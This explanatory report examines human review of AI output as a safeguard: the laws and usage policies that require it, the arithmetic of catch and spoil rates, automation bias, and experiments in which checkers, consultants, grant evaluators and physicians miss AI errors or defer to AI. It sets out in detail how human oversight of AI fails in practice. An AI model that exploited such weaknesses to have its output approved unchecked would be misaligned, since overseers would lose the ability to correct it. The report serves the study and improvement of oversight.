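# Low-effort human review as the weak link in human-in-the-loop AI safeguards

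## What human review is meant to do, and how to measure what it catches

A human-in-the-loop safeguard requires a person to approve the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. Hospitals, insurers, translation agencies, social media companies and government offices use such safeguards, as do the makers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts. The argument that a system is safe enough to use often depends on this reviewer. Even a fairly unreliable system can do useful work without much harm if the reviewer catches its mistakes, but if the reviewer approves everything without checking, the system is in effect unsupervised, even though a person is named as having approved its output.

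An insurer might use a model to read a claim form, the policy and the medical notes, and draft a refusal. A claims handler sees the draft on a screen with buttons to approve, edit or reject it. If the handler presses "approve", the letter goes out. The software records only the click, so the record is the same whether the handler read for ten minutes or not at all.

To distinguish those cases, this report calls a person a relayer if AI output must pass through them before it takes effect, whether or not they examine it. A reviewer is a relayer whose job is to examine the output and who may change or reject it. In practice, many reviewers pass output on without examining it.

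For a handler's approval to mean much, they need time to read the claim as well as the draft, and enough skill to recognise a bad refusal. They need the information the model worked from, because they can't tell from a fluent draft that the model skipped a page. They need the authority to overrule the system. They also need a reason to care whether the refusal is right, which they may lack if their employer judges them by files closed per hour.

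Operators who have the authority to override a system may hold back for fear that its recommendation will turn out to have been correct, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Sometimes reviewers have no such authority. The briefing's example is the algorithm that the UK exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

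### Who requires review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the oldest of the current European rules. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but these come with safeguards, which the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists as the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A human reviewer can therefore enter the process before the decision, which keeps it from being solely automated, or afterwards, when someone complains.

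Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if any human click were enough, a company could escape it by hiring someone to press a button. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities of the time, rule this out. The Spanish authority quotes the relevant passage in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". That person should also consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly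 on the score.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that proposal. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next, White reported the following day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

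In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on how to judge whether involvement is meaningful. The regulator's companion report on recruitment, described in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, found that tools sold as "decision-support" often ran without meaningful human involvement. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

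The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a matter of product safety. It divides duties for "high-risk" systems between providers, who develop them, and deployers, who use them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, current as of 27 July 2026, providers must build these systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay alert to the risk that they will trust the system too much or accept its output without thinking. Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

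Neither article makes a person approve every output before it takes effect, so a system can comply with something looser than a human-in-the-loop safeguard. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. (Separate EU rules stop online platforms from settling users' complaints by automated means alone.)

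These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and asylum. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

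Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act requires the provider to enable awareness of over-reliance, although the over-reliance happens in the deployer's workplace, under its deadlines. They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce this duty, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on the AI requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. They would like the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both provider and deployer to it.

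AI developers also require human review by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with the power to change a high-risk recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. The requirement covers eleven areas, including medical diagnosis, credit, hiring and public benefits. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate output in the field, must hold a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". They also forbid offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They do not specify what the reviewer has to do.

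None of these laws or policies sets a minimum review time per item or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A deployer can document training, authority and a sign-off procedure and still not know whether the review works.

### What review is for

Catching errors is only one purpose of review, and people who argue about whether a safeguard "works" are often thinking of different ones.

A person whom an agency turns down for a benefit may want another person to hear them out, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. The right to express a point of view and contest a decision gives them that chance. A flawless machine would not meet this need, nor would a careful reviewer who never heard the applicant's side. Concern for the affected person also helps explain why Anthropic's policy, where the law permits, does not require human review of a recommendation to pay an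 insurance claim in full or grant a public benefit. Wrongly paying a claim is still an error, but it harms the insurer rather than the claimant.

Review also gives people someone to blame. When something goes wrong, the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever signed off, which suits the companies further up the chain. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes developers' terms of use, including OpenAI's requirement that a licensed professional be involved, as a way of shifting liability onto users.

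The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its usual name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the legal and moral blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation and displays that had confused them. A claims handler with forty seconds per file is in a similar position, because their name is on a wrongful refusal that they could do little to prevent.

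In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Drawing on experiments and field studies, Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that, because everyone assumes people can do it, the policies lend legitimacy to algorithms that agencies should perhaps not be using at all. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm in the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system. A forum post titled *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends the same shift to "institutional oversight" for the EU. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter says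 that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

There is a decent case for keeping the rules anyway. Even a mediocre reviewer removes some errors when there are many. A legal standard of meaningful involvement also gives regulators something to enforce, as when the ICO checks whether a system labelled "decision-support" is making the decisions in practice. Repealing a review requirement would probably leave people facing automated decisions with no one to appeal to, since repeal would not create the institutional oversight Green proposes.

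Whether a weak human check helps depends largely on what would happen without the rule requiring it. If an agency would run the algorithm anyway, a weak check is better than none, provided the reviewer doesn't spoil too much good output. If the agency could only get the algorithm approved by promising a reviewer, then a reviewer who catches little has made things worse, and Green is right. In both cases, someone has to measure how much the reviewer catches.

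### Counting what review does

The base rate of error is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The spoil rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or makes worse. Residual error is the share of outputs that are wrong after review.

People tend to forget the spoil rate. A translator who is post-editing, or correcting a machine translation, can replace a right word with a wrong one, and a fraud analyst can block an honest customer's payment. The EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines always do better together as a flawed assumption about oversight, and quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that hybrid systems can "foster the worst of both worlds".

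An invented example shows how the four quantities interact. Suppose two AI systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and one gets 50 wrong while the other gets 10 wrong. In both cases, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs and spoils 1% of the right ones. The table compares the results.

| | 50 wrong at the start | 10 wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 20 | 4 |
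| Right outputs spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 29.5 | 13.9 |

Review cuts the errors from 50 to about 30 with the weaker system, but the same reviewer, working just as well, raises them from 10 to about 14 with the better one. The better system makes so few errors that the reviewer ruins more good outputs than they fix bad ones, even though they ruin only a small share of the good outputs.

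The general rule follows in a couple of lines. Write e for the base rate of error, c for the catch rate and s for the spoil rate. Review removes e × c errors per output and adds (1 − e) × s new ones, so the residual error is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s.

This is lower than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s,

or, solving for e, only if e > s / (c + s). In the example that is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. If fewer than about one output in 61 is wrong to begin with, this reviewer adds errors on balance.

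That rule is based on the number of errors, but errors differ in harm, so error counts alone are not enough to judge whether a safeguard is worth having. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much damage as a spoiled output, as might happen if a miss means an untreated illness and a spoiled output means an unnecessary second test. If a spoiled output counts as one unit of harm, the better system's 10 errors come to 100 units without review. With review, 4 misses and about 10 spoiled outputs come to about 50 units. Review has halved the harm while increasing the number of errors, and the break-even base rate drops from 1.6% to roughly 0.17%. If instead a spoiled output does ten times as much damage as a missed error, because a wrongly blocked payment ruins someone and a missed error costs a few dollars, the break-even rate rises to about 14%.

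The formula also treats a wrong output as obvious once someone looks closely, which is often untrue of judgments such as whether a post is hateful. It treats the catch rate as a fixed property of the reviewer too, which is more misleading because catch rates depend heavily on what the machine does.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice, as when a claims handler accepts a system's recommendation to refuse a claim that the file supports paying. They may also miss problems the machine did not flag, because they have come to assume that no alert means no problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both forms in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with volunteers on a simulated flight task. Volunteers with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid overlooked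 events when the aid failed to prompt them, and did worse at monitoring than volunteers who had no aid. They also followed mistaken directives from the aid that contradicted their training and correct instrument readings.

Expertise does not remove the problem. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. If people follow a system in nearly every case, their review has little effect. The EDPS therefore recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the process is automated and add effective oversight.

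In a follow-up, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer of these errors if they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This complicates Elish's point a little, since some exposure to blame seems to make people check, though presumably only if they have the time and means. Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Some reviewers have the opposite bias, a distrust of machine advice, and will tend to spoil good output. Laux and Ruschemeier list this "algorithm aversion" among the biases that the AI Act does not mention.

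Well before any of these experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are poorly suited to monitoring. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with chemical plants and flight decks, describes designers who see the operator as unreliable, automate as much as possible, and leave the operator to watch over the result. But laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The operator's skills also fade with disuse, so the person who must take over in a crisis is out of practice. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, or weighs more factors, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

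Not all of this applies to someone reviewing AI output. A claims handler gets a new file every few minutes and has to work on it, unlike an operator watching a steady dial. But the last step of Bainbridge's argument applies well. A reviewer who could not have written the output, at least not in the time available, ends up judging whether it looks acceptable, and a language model's mistakes usually do look acceptable.

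Rare errors are the hardest to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop each search sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there". Reviewers on the job also have an incentive to skip checks. Every check takes effort, and if 99 in 100 turn up nothing, a reviewer under time pressure learns that skipping them has no visible consequences.

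If the scarcity of errors in the better system, which produces 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, has lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 30%, review leaves about 17 errors where there were 10. The number may be lower, because a reviewer who seldom objects will also spoil fewer correct outputs. If the spoil rate drops from 1% to 0.2% at the same time, about 9 errors remain, slightly better than no review. In either case, review is far less effective than it was for the worse system, and a deployer who measured the catch rate only in the early, error-prone months would not know this.

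### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

How often reviewers change something is a poor measure of what review catches. In the invented example, the reviewer of the better system alters or rejects about 16 outputs in 1,000, and about 10 of those 16 interventions do damage. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because it might mean that the AI is good or that nobody is reading.

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant known errors among the items being reviewed. Airport X-ray screening is the established example. Real bombs in hand luggage are so rare that a screener could go a whole career without seeing one, so ordinary records cannot show whether that screener would notice. Airports therefore use software called threat image projection, which inserts the image of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then shows the screener whether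 they caught or missed the artificial threat, and logs the result to build up a catch rate for each screener over months.

The same design works for AI output. Someone prepares wrong outputs of the kinds that matter, mixes them unmarked into the reviewer's queue, and blocks any that the reviewer approves. When the system rarely makes mistakes, this takes much less checking than finding natural errors. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Finding 100 natural errors at a base rate of 1% would require thoroughly rechecking about 10,000 outputs. Planting errors also means that reviewers see them more often, which should counteract some of the inattention that sets in when errors are rare.

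For the same reason, a queue full of planted errors will overstate a reviewer's catch rate if their normal queue contains almost none, so planted errors have to be fairly rare. They also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. Screeners can come to recognise images they have seen before, and a reviewer who spots a crudely altered figure may still pass a plausible invented one. This method can't test for kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of, and it measures only the catch rate. Measuring the spoil rate requires tracking outputs already known to be correct through the same queue and counting how many come out worse.

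## Paid checkers verifying figures extracted by AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people in the United States checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in company reports. Few review jobs are simpler, since participants had the source table on the screen and only had to say whether the figure was right. An earlier preprint (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment at greater length.

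The participants came from Prolific, an online platform where people complete studies and small jobs for pay. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value, attributed to an AI, for one year and one "scope", the standard accounting category for emissions. Participants were asked whether the value was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

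The researchers had in fact chosen the values by hand, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already worked out the right answers, so the researchers could measure the spoil rate as well as the catch rate. They scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a right one.

### The cost of saying no

In many review tools, a checker can accept a figure with one click, but to reject it they have to type the right figure, write a reason or reopen the file. A checker who wants to finish will therefore tend to accept, even without being consciously lazy. Checkers often suspect that a figure is wrong without being certain, and the extra work means they have to be more suspicious before they act.

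A simple model, which is not in the paper, makes this more precise. Let p be the checker's estimate of the probability that a value is wrong, b what it is worth to them to get the item right, and k the cost to them of the extra work. Accepting gives them (1 − p) × b on average, and flagging gives them p × b − k. They will flag the value only if

p > 1/2 + k / (2b).

If flagging takes no extra work, checkers flag any figure that looks more likely wrong than right. If they would give up half the value of a right answer to avoid the extra work, they need to be 75% sure the figure is wrong before they flag it. If they would give up the full value, they never flag, even when they are certain.

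The model predicts that extra work will reduce flags on both correct and incorrect values, and that paying for accuracy will offset this effect because pay raises b. Beck and colleagues varied the work, the pay, and the quality of the first few AI values, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
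| Work of flagging | Click "incorrect", or click and type the right value | With typing: fewer errors caught, fewer false flags, 68% of values handled correctly against 66% |
| First three AI values | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Pay for accuracy | No bonus, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | Slightly more flags, no gain in accuracy |

The first prediction held. Participants who had to type a correction let more wrong values through, though Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have changed the kind of mistakes participants made, with little effect on the total.

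Reluctance to do the work may not be the whole explanation. Participants have to find the right value before they can type it, and while looking, some may discover that the AI's number was right. That would reduce false flags even if everyone did the work properly, but it doesn't explain the additional missed errors as well. Presumably some people suspected a mistake, couldn't find the right number or didn't want to look for it, and clicked "correct".

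If missed errors are the more serious mistake, Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the job, so that one group only judges the values and another corrects those the first group flags. Rejecting a value then takes the judge no more effort than accepting it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that fits with this. They found that changing the mental effort and benefits of engaging with an AI's explanations could reduce how often people accept its wrong decisions.

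### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82% of the values with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table (the wrong year or scope). But they caught only 31% of the values that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Most participants also failed to accept a correct value, which the AI had taken from a BlackBerry table. Only 21% accepted it, and recognising that it was right required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Participants were fairly good at comparing a number with a table cell but poor at deciding whether it was the right kind of number. They were therefore best at the task where an organisation needs them least, since a simple program could also find many of the digit slips by checking whether the number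 appears in the table.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what such checkers are worth. If the four scored errors were one of each kind (digit slip, wrong year, wrong scope, broken rule), participants caught about two thirds of them. Overall accuracy of about 67% then implies that they also flagged about a third of the right values, mostly because of BlackBerry. By the break-even rule, checkers like these add errors to any system that is wrong less than about a third of the time. Without the BlackBerry table, the threshold falls to about 13%, which is still a high error rate for a system that somebody wants to deploy. (A false flag does no lasting damage if a second person looks at it, which is another argument for splitting the job.)

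Time records would not have helped a manager much. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 seconds on tables with a right one, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjustment for other characteristics. After adjustment, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false flags.

### Whether pay makes people check

The bonus did not make up for the effort of flagging. Participants with a chance of a bonus were no more accurate than those without, and the results barely changed when the researchers allowed the bonus's effect to depend on the typing requirement.

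This is weak evidence against paying for accuracy in general, because the bonus was so small. One participant in ten could win £0.75, so the offer was worth 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the £1.95 fee. In the model's terms, b hardly changed. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the sum may have been too low or have seemed out of reach. They also think that participants may already have been trying their best, since some wrote in to say that they cared about the task. In that case, their accuracy was limited by their knowledge of the accounting rules, which a bonus would not teach them in the minute or so they spent on a table.

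Stronger incentives do seem to have some effect. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and could always decline to answer. People with access to that advice almost stopped declining, and gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it, while their confidence nearly doubled. When right answers were rewarded and wrong ones penalised, participants followed the advice less and were more accurate, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. Answering a quiz is not the same as checking an extracted figure, but the experiments suggest that financial incentives can only partly restore people's scepticism.

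What an employer pays for also affects what people check. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers on real requests for $10,000 loans. They could look at an explanation of why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were the most likely to skip the explanation. They had a financial reason to follow the AI if it predicted repayment well, but none to find out whether it was biased.

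### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Beck and colleagues expected people who first saw three wrong values to distrust the rest, but seeing the errors first made no real difference. Participants' general attitude to AI mattered more than any other characteristic the researchers measured, including age and sex.

The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a survey of 1,230 of the participants. The more sceptical half of those surveyed flagged more values, caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false flags. People who liked AI and automation let more wrong values through. The participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed about as well as the enthusiasts. This is unwelcome because they are the people an organisation would get if it simply posted the job online.

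The experiment gives only modest support for recruiting sceptics as checkers. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. The test also favoured suspicion, because most of the scored values were wrong. A participant who flagged every value would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every value 43%. In a queue where one value in a hundred is wrong, the same readiness to flag would produce mostly false alarms. Beck and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

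### Editing a draft that is better than the editor

The emissions checkers could only accept or flag each figure. Office workers can usually rewrite the AI's output too, which can improve it or make it worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the Yale economist Ali Merali tested how the finished work changes as the AI gets better. In this randomised trial, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each worked either without AI or with one of thirteen language models of different sizes and ages.

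The tasks resembled ordinary professional work, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating vendor contracts, and took about 26 minutes on average. Experts with more than five years in the field graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it scored at least 5.

On the tasks that required only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged a grade of 3.52, and people with any of the models averaged 4.34. Merali then had the models do the same tasks alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But the grades of people working with the models stayed at about 4.35, whichever model they had.

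People added more than half a point to the work of the weaker models, which earned 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but they made the work of the strongest models, which earned 5 to 6 alone, worse. Someone who forwarded the strongest model's answer unread would on average have received a higher grade than the professionals did, and would usually have earned the bonus too.

Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, and that they can't improve a draft that is much better than their own work and instead pull it down towards their own level. The first explanation doesn't account for the losses, because someone who wants to finish quickly and has an excellent draft will leave it alone and keep the high grade. For the grade to fall to 4.35, people must have changed the good drafts, used only parts of them or never obtained them.

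The trial doesn't establish how much of the loss came from editing, because participants did not receive a finished draft to approve. They had a chatbot and a task, and someone who described the task badly or asked about only part of it would have got a worse answer than the model gave on its own. The grades also measure quality rather than errors, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a spoil rate. Participants worked on short tasks in a plain text chat with limited access to tools.

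An earlier trial by the same economist, Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had a different result. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of thirteen models or none. A tenfold increase in computing power raised the grade of the finished translation by 0.18 standard deviations, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. So people do not always cancel out the benefit of a better model. This may depend on how close the draft is to being usable without changes, but two trials are too few to be sure.

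### When the AI gives reasons

A written justification tells the reviewer what to look for, but it also offers a shortcut, because reading it takes less effort than reading the material it is about. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such justifications on real decisions at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In the study, led from Harvard Business School, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the programme's community screened 48 entries to a health equity competition and decided which should go on to the next round.

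Some evaluators worked unaided, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. Adding the rationale made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on matters of opinion, but made no difference on factual criteria. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as other evaluators.

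Agreeing with the AI was not necessarily a mistake. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment and found that both groups with AI made better decisions than the unaided group. The rationales increased agreement but did not improve quality any further. In a 2026 version of the research, as summarised in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), recommendations given alone improved on human judgment, but the same recommendations with rationales did not.

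The damage came mainly from wrong rejections. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newer version as finding that rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning good entries they turned down. The researchers explain that evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves. This casts doubt on the earlier reading in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, which presented the extra rejections as a sign of rigour.

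The overall agreement rate would have hidden all this, because it was about the same in both AI groups even though only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the newer version, puts agreement at roughly 75% with or without a rationale. Evaluators working without AI reached the same verdict as the model 54% of the time.

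"Wrong" also has a weaker meaning here than in the emissions task. Okoone describes the benchmark as the judgment of four experts, and nobody knows whether the entries they favoured would have succeeded. The experiment can establish only that rationales moved evaluators away from the panel's view on some promising entries. *Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that organisations screening ideas should withhold rationales. One experiment seems too little evidence for that, and rejected applicants may well want the reasons. Organisations could avoid this conflict by showing reviewers the rationales only after they have recorded a judgment, a form of cognitive forcing, but this experiment didn't test that.

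### How far online participants resemble staff

The participants in the emissions experiment closely resemble the online workers whom companies hire to check AI-generated labels, but they are a poorer stand-in for a bank's compliance team. They were experienced at online piecework, with a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific.

Permanent staff who check emissions figures every day would learn the accounting rules within weeks, and would probably do much better than 31% on the errors that depend on those rules. They may also have to answer to a manager for what they approve, and the experiments on accountability suggest this would make them more careful.

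Other differences probably favour the online participants. They spent around nine minutes on ten tables, too little time to get as bored as staff might over a full shift, and Beck and colleagues point out that typing corrections might become more burdensome as a task goes on. They also met errors constantly, so they were less likely to grow careless than staff who check a good system and rarely find any. First impressions had no effect in the study, but participants formed them over only three tables, which is too few to show how staff would behave after six months with a system that was nearly always right.

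Professional skill alone doesn't seem to stop people from deferring to AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Four points in the analysis each had two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Neither option was wrong, so this was not a failure to catch errors. But when asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor who read those justifications would have had little reason to suspect that the practitioners had deferred to the agent.

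## Doctors sending AI-drafted replies to patients

If a doctor approves an AI-drafted reply that contains a mistake, a seriously ill patient may stay home. But doctors have years of training in the subject they're reviewing, unlike most of the people who checked emissions figures.

A patient writes to the clinic, for example about a symptom, a test result or a prescription, through its portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. The message arrives in an inbox in the record software, which in many American hospitals comes from the company Epic. A language model drafts a reply from the message and some details in the record. No reply goes to the patient until a doctor or nurse opens the message and either sends the draft as it stands, edits it and sends it, or discards it and sends their own.

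Hospitals want help answering patient messages because clinicians are receiving far more of them. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the number of messages patients wrote rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, while office visits rose too. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

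### Four wrong drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review AI-drafted replies in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, editing the AI's replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers knew about. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed about two thirds of these drafts on average. Only one physician dealt with all four.

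Medical Economics describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged that error.

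At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, and on average two thirds did, so no error can have been much easier to catch than the others. About as many physicians missed the misspelled medicine as missed the blood clot, which suggests that a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unchanged. Twenty physicians reviewed four wrong drafts each, for a total of 80 reviews. In about 53 of those, the physician left the error in, but in only 28 to 36 did the physician leave the whole draft untouched. In the other 17 to 25, the physician edited the message and still sent the error. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these edited replies as successes.

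Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. These ratings fit what the physicians had noticed. The average physician caught one or two errors in 18 drafts, which made the tool seem right more than nine times in ten. Reviewers base their trust on the errors they catch, so a hospital can't use a satisfaction survey to find out how many errors they miss.

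Each physician fixed 1.3 wrong drafts on average, so the review still reduced the number of wrong replies sent as long as they added errors to no more than one of the 14 sound drafts. The study's main outcome was whether physicians addressed the errors, so it doesn't settle how many sound drafts they made worse.

### How far the result carries over

Twenty physicians is a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also too few to represent all the mistakes a model makes.

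It is unclear whether the simulation led the physicians to miss more errors or fewer. They might have missed more because no real patient was at risk and they had never met the people in the messages. But they also knew that researchers would look at their replies, and they did not have to fit the messages in between appointments, which might have helped them catch more.

A more serious gap is that no comparison group answered the same messages without drafts. A doctor writing from scratch might also have taken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug, in which case the draft did no extra harm. Two studies of hospital paperwork give some idea of what a comparison might find. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes found six omissions and one invented detail. When six physicians wrote notes by hand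 for the six cases with omissions, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. The AI's invented detail was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one did not.

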